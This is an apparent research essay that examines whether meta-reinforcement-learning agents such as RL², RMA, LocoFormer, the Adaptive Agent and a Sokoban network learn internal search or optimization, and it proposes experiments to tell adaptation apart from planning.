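Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that meta-RL isn't a special case. Conjecture, an AI safety company, lists four conditions under which an agent can learn an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. Its observations carry information about reward.
2. Its observations carry information about its past actions.
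3. It has a memory that lasts from step to step.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Most training meets the first two conditions, since agents usually see the results of their actions. Capable agents also tend to have memory, and those without it can store information in the environment, as the band law does in the sign example. The fourth condition is the least obvious, but Conjecture argues that even "solve this maze" is a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies, or if random choices bring the agent to the same place by different routes.

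This makes the fourth condition too weak. Suppose an agent always sees its position in a maze that never changes. A memoryless policy can store the best move for each position and work from any starting point, because the best move doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Different starts give the agent something to learn during a run only if they differ in a way it can't see.

Hidden differences don't always lead an agent to learn an inner algorithm, because one fixed rule may work for all of them, as it nearly did for many of the cars in the racing game. In Ghosh and colleagues' clothing task, the agent memorized the training pictures, so training stopped rewarding good second guesses. The four conditions therefore allow an agent to learn an inner algorithm but don't make it likely that every agent will.

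Conjecture agrees that adaptation isn't dangerous in itself and says the main worry is agents that search or plan. To argue that larger meta-RL agents will probably learn to plan, it starts from a formula based on work by Ortega and colleagues. In simplified notation:

P(action | history) = Σ over θ of P(action is best | θ, history) × P(θ | history)

An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely values of θ, working out the best action for each, and choosing an action that does well across them. Conjecture notes that these steps resemble planning.

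However, the formula describes Thompson sampling, not RL². In Wang and colleagues' bandit, it gives the informative arm a probability of zero because that arm is not the best action for any known θ, but their trained agent pulled that arm first.

The correct calculation of total reward includes what the agent will do with the information it gains. This lookahead strengthens the resemblance to planning, but the three-pull bandit shows that a policy can follow the result of the calculation without performing it. Conjecture acknowledges this possibility, saying that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the whole formula at once.

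Its other evidence was that the Sokoban agents of Guez et al. behaved as if they planned, and it called for examining the internals of such agents. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. have since decoded plans in them. This supports the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce planning, but Sokoban has no hidden information, so these agents had no task to identify. There is still no direct evidence that adaptation in a meta-RL agent involves planning.

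### Whether varied training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give a different reason to expect internal optimizers, based on how varied the training environments are. Their toy model measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can prepare a response to each situation in advance, or it can build a network that does x bits of optimization while running, which costs f(x) bits to build. The total for each situation is

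(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Prepared responses have to share the budget among all N situations, while the running network can apply its full x bits to whichever one it meets. As an illustration, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The best split is then:

| Situations N | Bits prepared per situation | Bits at run time, x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

LocoFormer trained on about 100,000 bodies and the Adaptive Agent on a pool of 25 billion tasks, so the model seems to predict a lot of run-time optimization in both. But the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Two robot bodies may need nearly the same gait, in which case one prepared response covers both. The paper also notes that a network's computing power limits how much it can optimize at run time, and LocoFormer has to choose an action every 20 milliseconds.

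The policy can also gain bits at run time without search. In the sign example, the test push supplies one bit by ruling out one of two possibilities, and the policy extracts that bit with a subtraction and a division. The model is therefore a better argument for adaptation than for internal search.

Memory makes search easier to implement, because a network can save intermediate results and continue from them at the next step. Hubinger and colleagues list this as a factor that makes internal optimizers more likely. In 2019 they treated a network that stores information across episodes as hypothetical, though RL² already kept its memory across episode resets within one task.

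Millidge likewise expects the network's design to be the main constraint, since search usually needs many repeated steps and a single pass through a network has a fixed length. This limit applies to RMA's estimator, but much less to the robot hand or the Adaptive Agent, which can carry results from one pass to the next. A single pass can also fit a few steps of an iterative method. *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* argues that five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters would still not be very search-like, because most of the work happens in whatever process set the starting point and the error signal.

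SCOUT, the robot-arm method that corrects its estimate by gradient descent, shows how one could measure this share. Its results with and without gradient steps on the doors suggest that the learned starting point accounts for most of the successes, but the steps at run time clearly also matter.

### Which policies receive reward

An agent can learn what to pursue from reward only if information about reward reaches it while it runs. In most robot systems, reward is used only in training:

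| Policy | Inputs at run time | Reward included |
|---|---|---|
| RL² and Wang and colleagues' agents | Observation, last action, last reward | Yes |
| Adaptive Agent | Camera image, coded goal, visible rules, last action, last reward | Yes |
| Puck-pushing arm | Current state, last action | No |
| Rubik's Cube hand | Current goal, positions of the fingertips and cube, face angles | No |
| RMA | Current state, last action, estimate from past states and actions | No |
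| SPARC | Observations and past actions | No |

RMA can identify a heavy load, but it can't detect a change in how its designers want it to walk. If they later decided that a slower pace was better, changing the reward function would not affect the robot, because the running network never receives the reward.

RL² can learn which arm to prefer because its input includes the reward from the last pull. But that reward is just another number in the input. The network learned how to use it during training, and could do so with a fixed rule.

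The Adaptive Agent also receives its goal in coded form, so it does not have to infer the goal from reward. The reward it receives when the goal holds still helps it find out how to reach the goal. It is therefore unclear whether the agent would follow the coded goal or the reward if the two conflicted.

Other observations can partly replace reward. A robot's sensors register a fall, so LocoFormer could learn from falling even without a reward input. Training has already made the policy avoid falls, so it only needs to work out which movements cause them in its current body. But without reward or some other signal, it couldn't learn that lying down was now the right thing to do.

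Whether a system receives reward also doesn't determine whether it searches. A chess program that searches over moves using a built-in objective needs no reward during the game, while a bandit agent can respond to every reward it gets by following a simple rule, without searching.

### The definitions applied to each system

All the systems below steer towards a target, so they count as controllers in Demski's broad sense. His narrower category, the mesa-searcher, matches Hubinger and colleagues' definition and includes only systems whose search was learned.

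| Policy | Searches by an explicit objective | Direct or amortized | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test push on the sign plant | No | Neither; people derived the formula | The whole rule is known |
| Nagabandi and colleagues' planner | Yes, by design | Direct, with a learned model | It scores candidate action sequences |
| SCOUT | Yes, by design, but only for its estimate | Direct for the estimate, amortized for the action | It reduces prediction error by gradient descent |
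| RMA | Probably not | Amortized | Each network makes a single pass |
| RL² and similar bandit agents | Not shown | Amortized fits the evidence | Simple rules can match the best play |
| Rubik's Cube hand | Unknown | Amortized, perhaps with search inside | Probes looked for physical properties, not plans |
| LocoFormer | Unknown | Amortized, perhaps with search inside | Its internal states separate different bodies |
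| Adaptive Agent | Unknown | Amortized, perhaps with search inside | Its behaviour fits both accounts |
| Sokoban network | Disputed | Amortized, with planning inside | Plans are decodable, but scores for them are not |

Nagabandi and colleagues' planner and SCOUT are optimizers because their designers programmed them to search. SCOUT also searches for an explanation of what has happened, and its objective is to predict outcomes accurately. Even if training had produced this search, it would raise a different concern than a network that searches for actions to reach its own goal.

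The Sokoban network comes closest to being a learned internal optimizer. It meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but Taufeeque and colleagues, using a stricter definition, found no sign of search.

### Tests that could separate them

In a bandit task, one could reverse the reward signal after ten pulls, so that a successful pull reads 0 and a failed one reads 1. If the agent then moves to the arm that succeeds less often, it is learning what to pursue from its reward input. If it stays with the arm that earned more reward before the reversal, it may have a fixed preference or may not have seen enough new evidence. Neither result shows whether the agent searches.

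Changing the Adaptive Agent's goal would be more informative. Suppose it has discovered in earlier trials that objects A and B produce C, and that A and D produce E. Its encoded goal then changes from holding C to holding E. An agent that plans with the rules it has learned should combine A and D at once. One that only repeats what has earned reward would combine A and B again or start exploring. The agent's goal normally stays the same throughout an episode, so a failure could also mean that it never learned to handle such a change. Training it on similar changes could address this, but could also teach it a mapping that passes the test without planning, so the test should use combinations of rules left out of training.

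The Sokoban network did better when given extra computation steps before its first move, which suggests that it uses them to continue a useful calculation. Extra computation would not improve the output of RMA's estimator, because the same half second of history always produces the same eight numbers.

For the robot hand, LocoFormer or the Adaptive Agent, one could freeze the simulation, let the network process the same observation several times, and check whether its actions improve. A network trained without pauses might respond to the unchanged observations as if its body were stuck, so it would help to include harmless pauses in training and then test longer ones. Even a clear improvement would show only that the network repeats some calculation. It might be refining a single answer, as Newton's method does, without comparing alternatives.

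Overwriting RMA's estimate or the plan decoded from the Sokoban network can show that the policy uses it, but not that the policy searches. To show a search in the strict sense, researchers would have to find at least two candidate plans represented in the network at the same time, with a score for each. They could then lower the leading plan's score and see whether the agent switches to another.

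If no score can be found, researchers could still insert a plan slightly worse than the network's own into its memory and then stop intervening. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network usually replaced a bad plan once they stopped imposing it. Repeating this with plans that all reach the target but differ in length would help show whether the network compares their lengths or only drops plans that don't reach the target.
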